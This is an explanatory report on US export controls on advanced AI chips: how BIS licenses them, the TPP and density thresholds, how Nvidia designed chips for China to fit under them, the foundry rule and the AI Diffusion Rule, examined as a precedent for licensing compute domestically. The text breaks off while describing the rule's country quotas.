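# US export licensing of advanced AI chips as a model for licensing compute

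## How US export law turns a chip into a licensed good

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US export license to send the most capable AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and certain other destinations. Some people who work on AI policy want governments to license compute, the processing power these chips supply, at home too, to halt the development of superintelligence. They can point to the export system as a precedent. How much of it would carry over depends first on what export law licenses, which is narrower than it appears.

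### Why chips

An AI model is made from algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are information, which anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing, but compute comes from machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating those machines: outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can deny people access to the chips, and rules can refer to the number of operations a chip performs.

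The scale of advanced AI training helps make licensing practical. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Another jump of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity. Very few companies can pay for that, and fewer can make the parts. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms worldwide, while Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that controls nuclear exports.

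All of this assumes, as Belfield openly states, that more compute will keep producing more capable models. Better algorithms, or methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, would weaken the case for licensing compute. Compute is also only a proxy for dangerous abilities. Regulators would rather license those abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when a license would come too late.

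### The statute, the bureau and the regulations

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists separate legal authorities for US exports of arms, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use goods. For decades the rules on such goods rested on a temporary 1979 act, and whenever it lapsed, presidents kept the rules in force with emergency orders. The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on August 13, 2018, gave the rules a permanent statutory basis, according to *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

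The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS is small for the job. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that it had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and no long-term plan for how many it needs.

The 2018 act gives the Commerce Department wide powers for limited purposes. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, the department keeps a list of controlled items and a list of threatening foreign parties and uses. It can require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and make exceptions. It can also search and seize goods. Officials may use the act only to further its stated objectives. These include preserving American military superiority, keeping goods out of weapons programs and carrying out foreign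 policy, but not preventing an accident with an AI system inside the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines the three basic actions the rules cover. An export sends an item out of the United States in any manner. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes its end user or end use within the same foreign country. Sending a server from California to Singapore is therefore an export, and if the Singaporean buyer ships it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to someone else in Malaysia, or keeps it and uses it for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer. Any of these steps may need a US license, even when no American takes part.

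The EAR has no term like "export" for a chip that changes hands inside the United States. Every item on American soil is "subject to the EAR", but this only means that the bureau has jurisdiction over it, and a license requirement has to come from another provision. The regulations expressly exclude shipments among the states and territories from the definition of an export. The one well-known exception is the "deemed export", in which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as sending it abroad. That rule covers know-how, such as a chip's design, and has little to do with who uses a finished chip or what they run on it.

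The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped straight from a plant in Taiwan to a buyer in China. A foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. In October 2022 BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced computing chips bound for China. Because American software and tools are so common in chipmaking, US export law can reach most of the world's advanced chips.

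### Measuring a chip

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. The one for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and a sister category, 4A090, covers computers that contain them. The bureau created both in October 2022 and rewrote 3A090 a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main yardstick since then has been total processing performance, or TPP:

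TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the chip performs about half as many operations a second and the product is the same, so a seller can't lower the TPP by quoting the 16-bit speed.

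Dividing the TPP of a chip or group of chips by 15,800, the TPP of one H100, converts it to H100-equivalents. A chip with a TPP of 7,900 counts as half an H100. The regulation, in the copy at CustomsMobile, requires anyone applying for a license to export AI hardware to add up the TPP of every chip in each export item, so an order of 1,000 H100s is listed at about 15.8 million. TPP is easy for an official to calculate from a data sheet, but it is a crude measure. It records theoretical top speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for training and running large models.

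### One application from start to finish

A US company that wants to sell those 1,000 H100s to a data center abroad first classifies the product. If it is unsure of the classification, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer. The company then works out whether it needs a license. *Part 730*, BIS's plain-language introduction to the EAR, states that "a relatively small percentage" of exports require an application.

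An export can need a license because of what the item is and where it is going. On paper, an H100 now needs one for every country, as a correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirms, but the worldwide requirement came in with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has said it will not enforce. An end-use control can also require a license because of how the item will be used, even if it could otherwise be exported without one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that, under the October 2022 controls, a seller who knew that certain less advanced chips would go into a supercomputer in China needed a license for them, although the same chips might have needed none for an ordinary office. The requirement depended on what the seller knew, and BIS warned exporters at the time to look into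 their customers and not rely on ignorance.

The buyer's identity can also trigger the license requirement. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the government regards as a threat, and a sale to one of them needs a license even for goods that others may buy without one. For some listed parties, a special foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to a wider range of foreign-made goods.

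Even when an export requires a license, a seller may be able to ship without applying for one by using a license exception. An exception is a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction, such as exporting certain replacement parts, and the seller must meet its terms.

If no exception applies, the seller files an application electronically. *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the classification, request missing documents, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis, and the rule treats one that does not respond as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes first to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides alone,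 then to two higher committees that vote, and finally to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spend investigating a buyer or negotiating terms. According to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications of every kind in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days.

The review policy affects the outcome of an application more than the license requirement does. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each sale without that presumption. For AI chips going to China, the October 2022 rule applied a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers and case-by-case review to facilities of companies headquartered in the United States or listed partner countries. Officials can therefore change a near-ban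 into an ordinary permit system, or the reverse, while the license requirement stays in place. In January 2026 they moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

Licensing of sales to companies on the Entity List can change sharply between administrations. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for such sales, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, and that BIS granted 16 from April to December 2025. The bureau gave these figures to compare its new leadership favorably with the old, and it did not say how many applications it had refused. The periods also differ in length, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Akin's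 *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) summarizes a 2025 amendment that requires yearly reports to Congress on license applications involving listed parties.

BIS gives reasons when it refuses a license, and the applicant has 20 days to respond before the refusal takes effect. A license covers only the named item, parties and end use, up to a stated quantity and dollar value. It may carry conditions, which the seller must pass on in writing to the parties they bind. It generally lasts four years. The seller cannot transfer it to another company without approval, and BIS can revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue.

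### The check on the buyer

BIS can visit a buyer before it decides on a license or after the goods arrive, but it nearly always does so after. In fiscal year 2025, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 of them came before shipment, or roughly one for every 560 license applications.

In a post-shipment check, an analyst in the United States picks a delivery that looks risky, and an export control officer, usually based at an embassy, goes to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had vanished. An unfavorable or unverified result should put the buyer on a watch list.

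The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined these checks for China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 shipments to check, out of more than 9.3 million exports. That ratio is less bad than it sounds, because the total includes every kind of export and most exports need no license. BIS's handling of the 642 is harder to excuse. Ninety-nine were still open in the bureau's system months or years later, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. In 13 cases, a bad result had not led to a watch list entry. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the software could not alert them to overdue cases. The bureau accepted the audit's recommendations.

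Better software would fix the backlog, but not the problem Ansari points to. The controls depend on confirming where a chip is and what it is doing after the sale, but they provide no way to do so. An officer who finds 1,000 chips in their racks on a Tuesday learns only that they were there that day.

### Transfer, possession, use and training

A license can cover transferring a chip, possessing it, using it, or training a particular model. People who speak of "licensing compute" often don't distinguish between these, though they are very different to administer.

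Suppose a company in Texas buys 10,000 H100s from an American dealer, trains a model on them, rents them out for two years and then sells them to a firm overseas. Under a transfer license like those in export law, the final sale is the step that clearly requires an application. A possession license would bind the company for as long as it held the chips. Belfield proposes something close to this, in which governments would let only developers who accept oversight accumulate very large numbers of chips. A license for use would depend on which jobs the chips ran and for whom, so someone would have to keep records. Belfield suggests anonymized usage reports and audits of the largest data centers. A training license would cover a single run, modeled on the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

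TPP measures how fast a chip can compute, while the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. At full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would perform GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, and 1,000 would take about 230. Real runs take longer because chips operate well below full speed. A limit on how many chips a company may hold therefore slows a large run without forbidding it. A limit on the run itself cannot be enforced unless someone can see how long the chips worked and on what.

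Export law began by regulating transfers, and it mostly reaches other activities, such as use, through a transfer. An end-use control depends on the buyer's purpose, but it forbids the shipment. A license condition can restrict what a foreign buyer does with a chip, because the buyer accepted the condition to get it. The license's four-year term limits how long the seller may ship, and the buyer has nothing to renew. Part 734 comes closest to licensing use in a provision on software keys. If hardware needs a license, so does a key that lets a foreign customer run it, including a renewal key for a machine already in place.

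These export rules don't apply to most American owners. A US company can buy any number of H100s from a domestic seller, keep them indefinitely and train any model on them without an export license. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report very large training runs, but not to get permission for them, and it was revoked in January 2025.

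## The 2022 to 2024 rules on chips and chipmaking equipment

BIS first restricted AI chips by letter. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, that the company needed a license to ship its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to Nvidia's US securities filing, reprinted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its rival AMD also disclosed new restrictions (Fortune, 2022).

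Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) explains that BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will end up with a foreign military, but rarely does. A letter is quick because BIS doesn't have to write a public rule, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. According to Converge Digest (2022), this one also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore knew the approximate threshold six weeks before BIS published it.

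### The two-part test of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS turned the idea into a rule for every seller. Under the text in the Federal Register, a chip fell into the new category 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its links to chips other than memory had to carry a total of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Its processing power, calculated much as TPP is now, had to reach 4,800, equivalent to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Sellers had to base the calculation on the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

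Link speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting. A limit on link speed therefore makes it harder to combine many chips into one large machine but leaves a single chip as useful as before.

The A100 was close to both limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* lists it at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 far exceeded both limits.

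A single chip covered by 3A090 brings a general-purpose computer under 4A090, so exporters could not avoid the controls by mounting the chip in a server. A separate control covered supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion calculations a second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. This threshold applied to a whole installation, unlike those in 3A090, which applied to each chip.

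BIS justified these controls on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. One commenter on the rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons but replied that designing the most advanced ones requires advanced chips. Other commenters complained that they had been given too little time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts. Any government that plans to license compute would face the same trade-off, because advance notice helps companies prepare but also lets buyers stock up before the rules take effect.

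### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia responded by slowing the links. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* describes a new chip for China, the A800, that appeared to be compatible with the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Its processing power of 4,992 was still above the limit of 4,800. But the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, and the A800's links were below the limit of 600, so it needed no license under 3A090.

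The H800 did the same for the newer H100. Nvidia kept the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 gigabytes a second to about 400. A Chinese company could now buy the processing power of Nvidia's best chip without a license. Large clusters of H800s ran somewhat slower, but engineers can recover part of the lost speed by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

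Nvidia spoke openly about the A800. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden link speed, and Nvidia told Reuters that its chip met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. It also said production had begun in the third quarter, within about two months of the August letter. BIS took about a year to respond. Fortune (2023) described the new rules as an attempt to stop a trade that had helped lift Nvidia's market value past $1 trillion.

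### The October 2023 rewrite

In the new rule, BIS acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips those limits covered. It removed link speed from the test. In a reply to commenters in the same Federal Register document, BIS said it had kept link speed in 3A090, but the text of 3A090, which is what binds sellers, does not include it.

TPP replaced the old score, because companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". BIS then added a second measure:

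performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

The area includes only silicon that carries processing circuits and is made with advanced, three-dimensional transistors. It excludes memory placed next to the processor.

BIS added a density limit to stop buyers from matching the power of a banned chip by combining many smaller ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, but would still exceed the density limit, because power and area shrink together and the density stays at 19.4. Splitting it into ten equal chips would avoid the density limit, because each would have a TPP of 1,580 and BIS exempted chips below 1,600.

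The rule has two tiers, and a chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data center chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any | License, presumption of denial |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS under a license exception |
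| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS under a license exception |

The lower tier covered chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models. A seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment under a written purchase order, and BIS and the other agencies had 25 days to object. The exception did not cover sales to military users. BIS exempted most consumer chips, provided that their TPP was below 4,800 and the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centers. Sellers could ship more powerful gaming chips to China after giving the same notice.

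The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because both had a TPP above 4,800 and their slow links no longer exempted them. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that Nvidia would be unable to sell either chip to Chinese customers.

### Why the H20 could still be sold

Nvidia released another chip for China, the H20, in late 2023, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing power removed, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

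The H20 stays out of the upper tier because its TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800 and its density of 2.9 is below 5.92. It also stays out of the lower tier, because its TPP is 32 points below the first row's minimum of 2,400 and its density is below the second row's minimum of 3.2. A seller therefore needed neither a license nor a notice under 3A090.

The density limit favored large chips with modest performance. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip needed an area of more than 740 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2, and the H100's silicon was big enough. Nvidia could not go much higher on TPP, because at 2,400 or above an unrestricted chip needed a density below 1.6, and therefore an area of more than 1,500 square millimeters. Chipmaking machines can print a single piece of at most about 858 square millimeters, so a designer would have had to join several pieces and waste a great deal of expensive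 silicon. The H20 is almost exactly as powerful as the rule allowed for an unrestricted chip made from one piece.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
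| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia cut the H20's performance far more than it had cut the A800's. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, as measured by TPP. But Nvidia restored the fast links that BIS no longer measured, and gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

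3A090 did not limit how many H20s a customer could buy. The supercomputer control could still apply to H20s bound for a system large and dense enough to meet the definition of a supercomputer, but only if the seller knew of the plan. The government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025.

### The headquarters rule

BIS had also learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. The 2022 chip control depended mainly on where the goods were going, so a Chinese cloud company could, for example, put H100s in a data center in Germany and train its models there.

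The October 2023 rule closed this route by tying the license requirement to the buyer's ownership. A seller needs a license to send controlled chips anywhere if it knows they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 at the time. For example, a seller now needs a license to supply H100s to a Chinese firm's German subsidiary, but not to a French firm's.

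BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, so the requirement also covers chips made abroad with American tools. It applies if the Chinese-owned company is the purchaser, intermediate recipient or final user.

BIS also began requiring licenses for two other groups of countries where it worried about weapons proliferation or other security risks, except those also on a list of close partners. It set a presumption of approval for most buyers in these countries, which included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and a presumption of denial for buyers there with a Chinese parent company. The requirement let officials review each large sale in places where they feared diversion, the onward shipment of chips to China.

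The headquarters rule still depended on who received the chips. It did not cover a Singaporean company that bought H100s, kept them in its own building and rented them to a Chinese developer over the internet, because the developer never received the chips. BIS knew about this gap and, in the same document, asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to verify their customers' identities, but it did not write a license requirement for renting until November 2026.

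### Equipment and engineers

Blocking chip sales would have little lasting effect if China could make equally good chips itself. BIS wrote that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items", goods that Chinese companies needed but China did not make. The machines that print, etch and inspect advanced chips were the most important of these.

The October 2022 rule put some of this equipment into a new category, 3B090, which needs a license for China whoever the buyer is. A broader control covered any item under US jurisdiction, down to an ordinary spare part, if the seller knew that it would help to develop or make advanced chips at a factory in China. Wilson Sonsini lists the three kinds of factory that counted as advanced:

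- factories making logic chips, which do the processing, with three-dimensional transistors or at the "16/14 nanometer" generation or better
- factories making NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- factories making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less

A seller who could not find out what a factory made still needed a license to sell it chipmaking equipment and materials. Otherwise, a factory could have avoided the control by refusing to answer questions. Officials reviewed these applications under the same policy as applications for chips, so the presumption of denial did not apply to factories in China with American or partner-country owners.

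BIS also required American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone inside the United States to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if no American goods were involved. Help meant shipping equipment, arranging its shipment or servicing it. For example, an American engineer needed a license to repair a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory. One commenter warned that some engineers might give up their citizenship to keep working there, and called this a clear loophole. BIS replied that it had no authority over immigration and strongly discouraged doing so. In 2023 it exempted clerical work and carrying out decisions that others had already approved.

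The equipment controls had a weakness that the chip controls did not, because some of the essential machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, while American companies design most AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had kept these machines out of China since 2019, but ASML and its Japanese competitors could still sell China the previous generation, which can make quite advanced chips with more steps. In early 2023 the United States reached an understanding with both governments. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced previous-generation machines that September.

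The United States had some leverage in these talks. It normally claims no jurisdiction over a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. BIS removed that allowance for certain lithography machines meant for advanced chipmaking, so any controlled American content could bring a machine under US law. However, as Squire Patton Boggs explains, the allowance still applies if the country that first exports the machine also controls its export. Other governments could therefore keep deciding on their own companies' sales by adopting a similar control.

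BIS conceded that its controls might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap, after a commenter wrote that these suppliers had already done so in chipmaking materials.

### Memory and 140 more companies

On December 2, 2024, BIS announced another set of rules, which Squire Patton Boggs describes as completing a framework that the Biden administration had largely built. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms. For 16 listed organizations, some of them listed earlier, BIS extended its reach over foreign-made equipment, so that a machine built abroad could now fall under US law because it contained a single chip made with American technology. BIS exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

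The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. Most leading AI chips need HBM, and three companies, two South Korean and one American, made nearly all of the world's supply. The rule requires a license for HBM that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area. For example, a stack with an area of 100 square millimeters that moves 250 gigabytes per second scores 2.5, so it needs a license.

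Stacks that score below 3.3 can qualify for an exception, but only if the seller is based in the United States or a partner country and has no Chinese parent. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the site where it is joined to the processor. BIS wanted to allow ordinary production in Chinese packaging plants without letting loose memory reach Chinese makers of AI chips.

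The rule does not cover memory that the maker has already attached to a processor, and it classifies the combined chip by its processing power. Nvidia could therefore still ship H20s to China with their memory attached, while a Chinese company needed a license to buy similar memory separately.

BIS also published eight new warning signs, or "red flags", that oblige a seller to investigate before shipping. Several suggest how buyers had been getting around the factory thresholds, such as an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips, or a factory physically connected to a second building where advanced production takes place. Other red flags include a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, and a request to service a machine that somebody has altered since its sale. A new exception lets listed factories buy certain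 older equipment if they do not make advanced chips.

### Huawei, TSMC and the foundry rule

Most companies that design advanced chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. One foundry, the Taiwanese company TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A foundry knows a chip's design and who ordered it, but it may not know what product the chip will end up in or who will own it.

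BIS first tried to address this in October 2023 with a red flag. If a customer with a Chinese parent ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors, and the finished product would contain HBM, the foundry had to assume it probably needed a license unless it could show otherwise. But the flag applied only if the foundry knew these facts, and it might not know about the memory, which a different company may add later. BIS also added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 organizations in all. Foundries then needed a license to ship chips to them.

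Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and from 2020 TSMC needed a license to make advanced chips for it. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to analyze them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found silicon made by TSMC. It matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese design company. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

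The foundry had checked the name on the order and found that it was not on any list. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which officials presume that any chip made at roughly the 16/14 nanometer generation or better belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centers. A foundry could previously ship unless it had reason to think that a license was necessary. It now needs a license for a restricted destination or buyer unless it can rebut the presumption.

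It could do so in two main ways. The designer might be "approved", meaning that BIS has listed it by name, as it has Nvidia and Apple, or "authorized", a looser status for companies from Taiwan and allied countries. Or a trusted company, either the foundry itself or an approved packaging firm, could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The best phone processors of the time had about 20 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, so a Chinese phone company could still have its processors made in Taiwan. For chips without HBM, BIS scheduled higher limits for later years, up to 40 billion from 2029, evidently because it accepted that the transistor counts of ordinary chips would grow too.

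In November 2026, BIS tightened the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### Designers build to the threshold

A domestic compute license would also need a threshold, whether in chips owned, TPP installed at a site or operations used in a training run. Judging by the A800, H800 and H20, companies will aim for the most they can have without a license. This is legal and predictable, and it isn't a failure if regulators only want to keep companies below the threshold.

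A threshold's effect depends heavily on whether it measures the right thing. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits at once, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever kind of performance its customers would miss least. It did this with the A800 and H800, which defeated the rule's purpose. In 2023 BIS made a high TPP enough on its own to restrict a chip, and Nvidia had to remove 85 percent of the H100's processing power to make the H20. This was a real restriction, though the H20's memory made it more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

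A license for large data centers would run into the same problem. If the law covered sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, some companies would build two sites of 9,000 and connect them. BIS used performance density to guard against splitting a chip into smaller chips. The equivalent for data centers would be to add up the compute that one owner controls, or the compute at all sites that can work on the same job. Export law's limits on individual chips offer no model for this, because they don't restrict the total. Seven H20s have more TPP than one H100, but no provision of 3A090 adds up TPP across chips.

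Regulators also have to revise thresholds quickly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how states could verify agreements about AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that technical thresholds for chips are always imperfect but workable if governments monitor and renegotiate them. BIS took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had found in two months, even though the law lets BIS issue export controls before reading public comments, because the controls concern military and foreign affairs. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect the day it was released. A regulator of American data centers would normally have to publish a proposal and consider objections before acting, unless Congress exempted it, and a treaty organization would have to persuade its member states.

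### Counting chips at the factory

Chips can end up anywhere after they leave the factory, but nearly all advanced ones first pass through a few foundries, a few packaging companies and three makers of HBM. The foundry rule uses this bottleneck to decide which chips need a license. A government could also use it to find out how many chips exist. If a domestic license required owners to register their compute, officials could compare the registered total with the number of chips the factories had made.

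Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for AI chips with a built-in security processor, which could prove to other countries how the chips were being used. Because a country might secretly make chips without the processor, or stockpile unregistered ones, they want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the production of the security processors. The factory's machines might also be locked so that they could make a different design only with the body's permission.

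They also suggest examining random samples of the finished devices in detail. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, and somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 compromised devices, it would be over 99 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but miss a handful of bad chips. This makes it better suited to a license for very large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than to one meant to keep a dangerous finished model from running on a few.

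The Huawei episode shows a limit of counting chips at the factory. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made for Sophgo, but not who would end up using them. A factory count also doesn't track later sales or include chips made in factories that don't cooperate. Foreign foundries follow the American rule because they depend on American tools and customers. Chinese foundries that Washington has already cut off have much less reason to comply, and the chips they make for Chinese companies would be missing from the count unless China agreed to inspections.

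## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide license that was never enforced

The controls of 2022 to 2024 restricted each chip based on its performance but did not limit how many an eligible buyer could own. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS introduced such limits in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to send a chip in the upper tier of 3A090, such as an H100, to any foreign country, and it limited the total number that most countries could receive. It is the closest the United States has come to licensing compute worldwide. Sellers had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026.

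BIS had justified its earlier controls by arguing that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. Its new concern was large clusters of chips anywhere. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and BIS argued that exporting them, even to allied countries, carried some risk of theft or diversion. A worldwide license would let officials see where the chips were going and who would own them. BIS also argued on AI safety grounds that spreading the most advanced models and the largest clusters in stages would allow time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before it reached the rest of the world.

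### Partners, embargoed countries and everyone else

The rule divided the world into three groups. The favored group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Canada and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training very large models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

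The exception depended on the parent company's country as well as the location. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were not on the list, so a Polish company could not use the exception by buying through a German subsidiary.

BIS kept its existing restrictions for Macau and the embargoed countries of Group D:5, which include China. The remaining countries fell into a middle group, which Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts at more than 120. This group included India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland.

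### The quotas

Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 through 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

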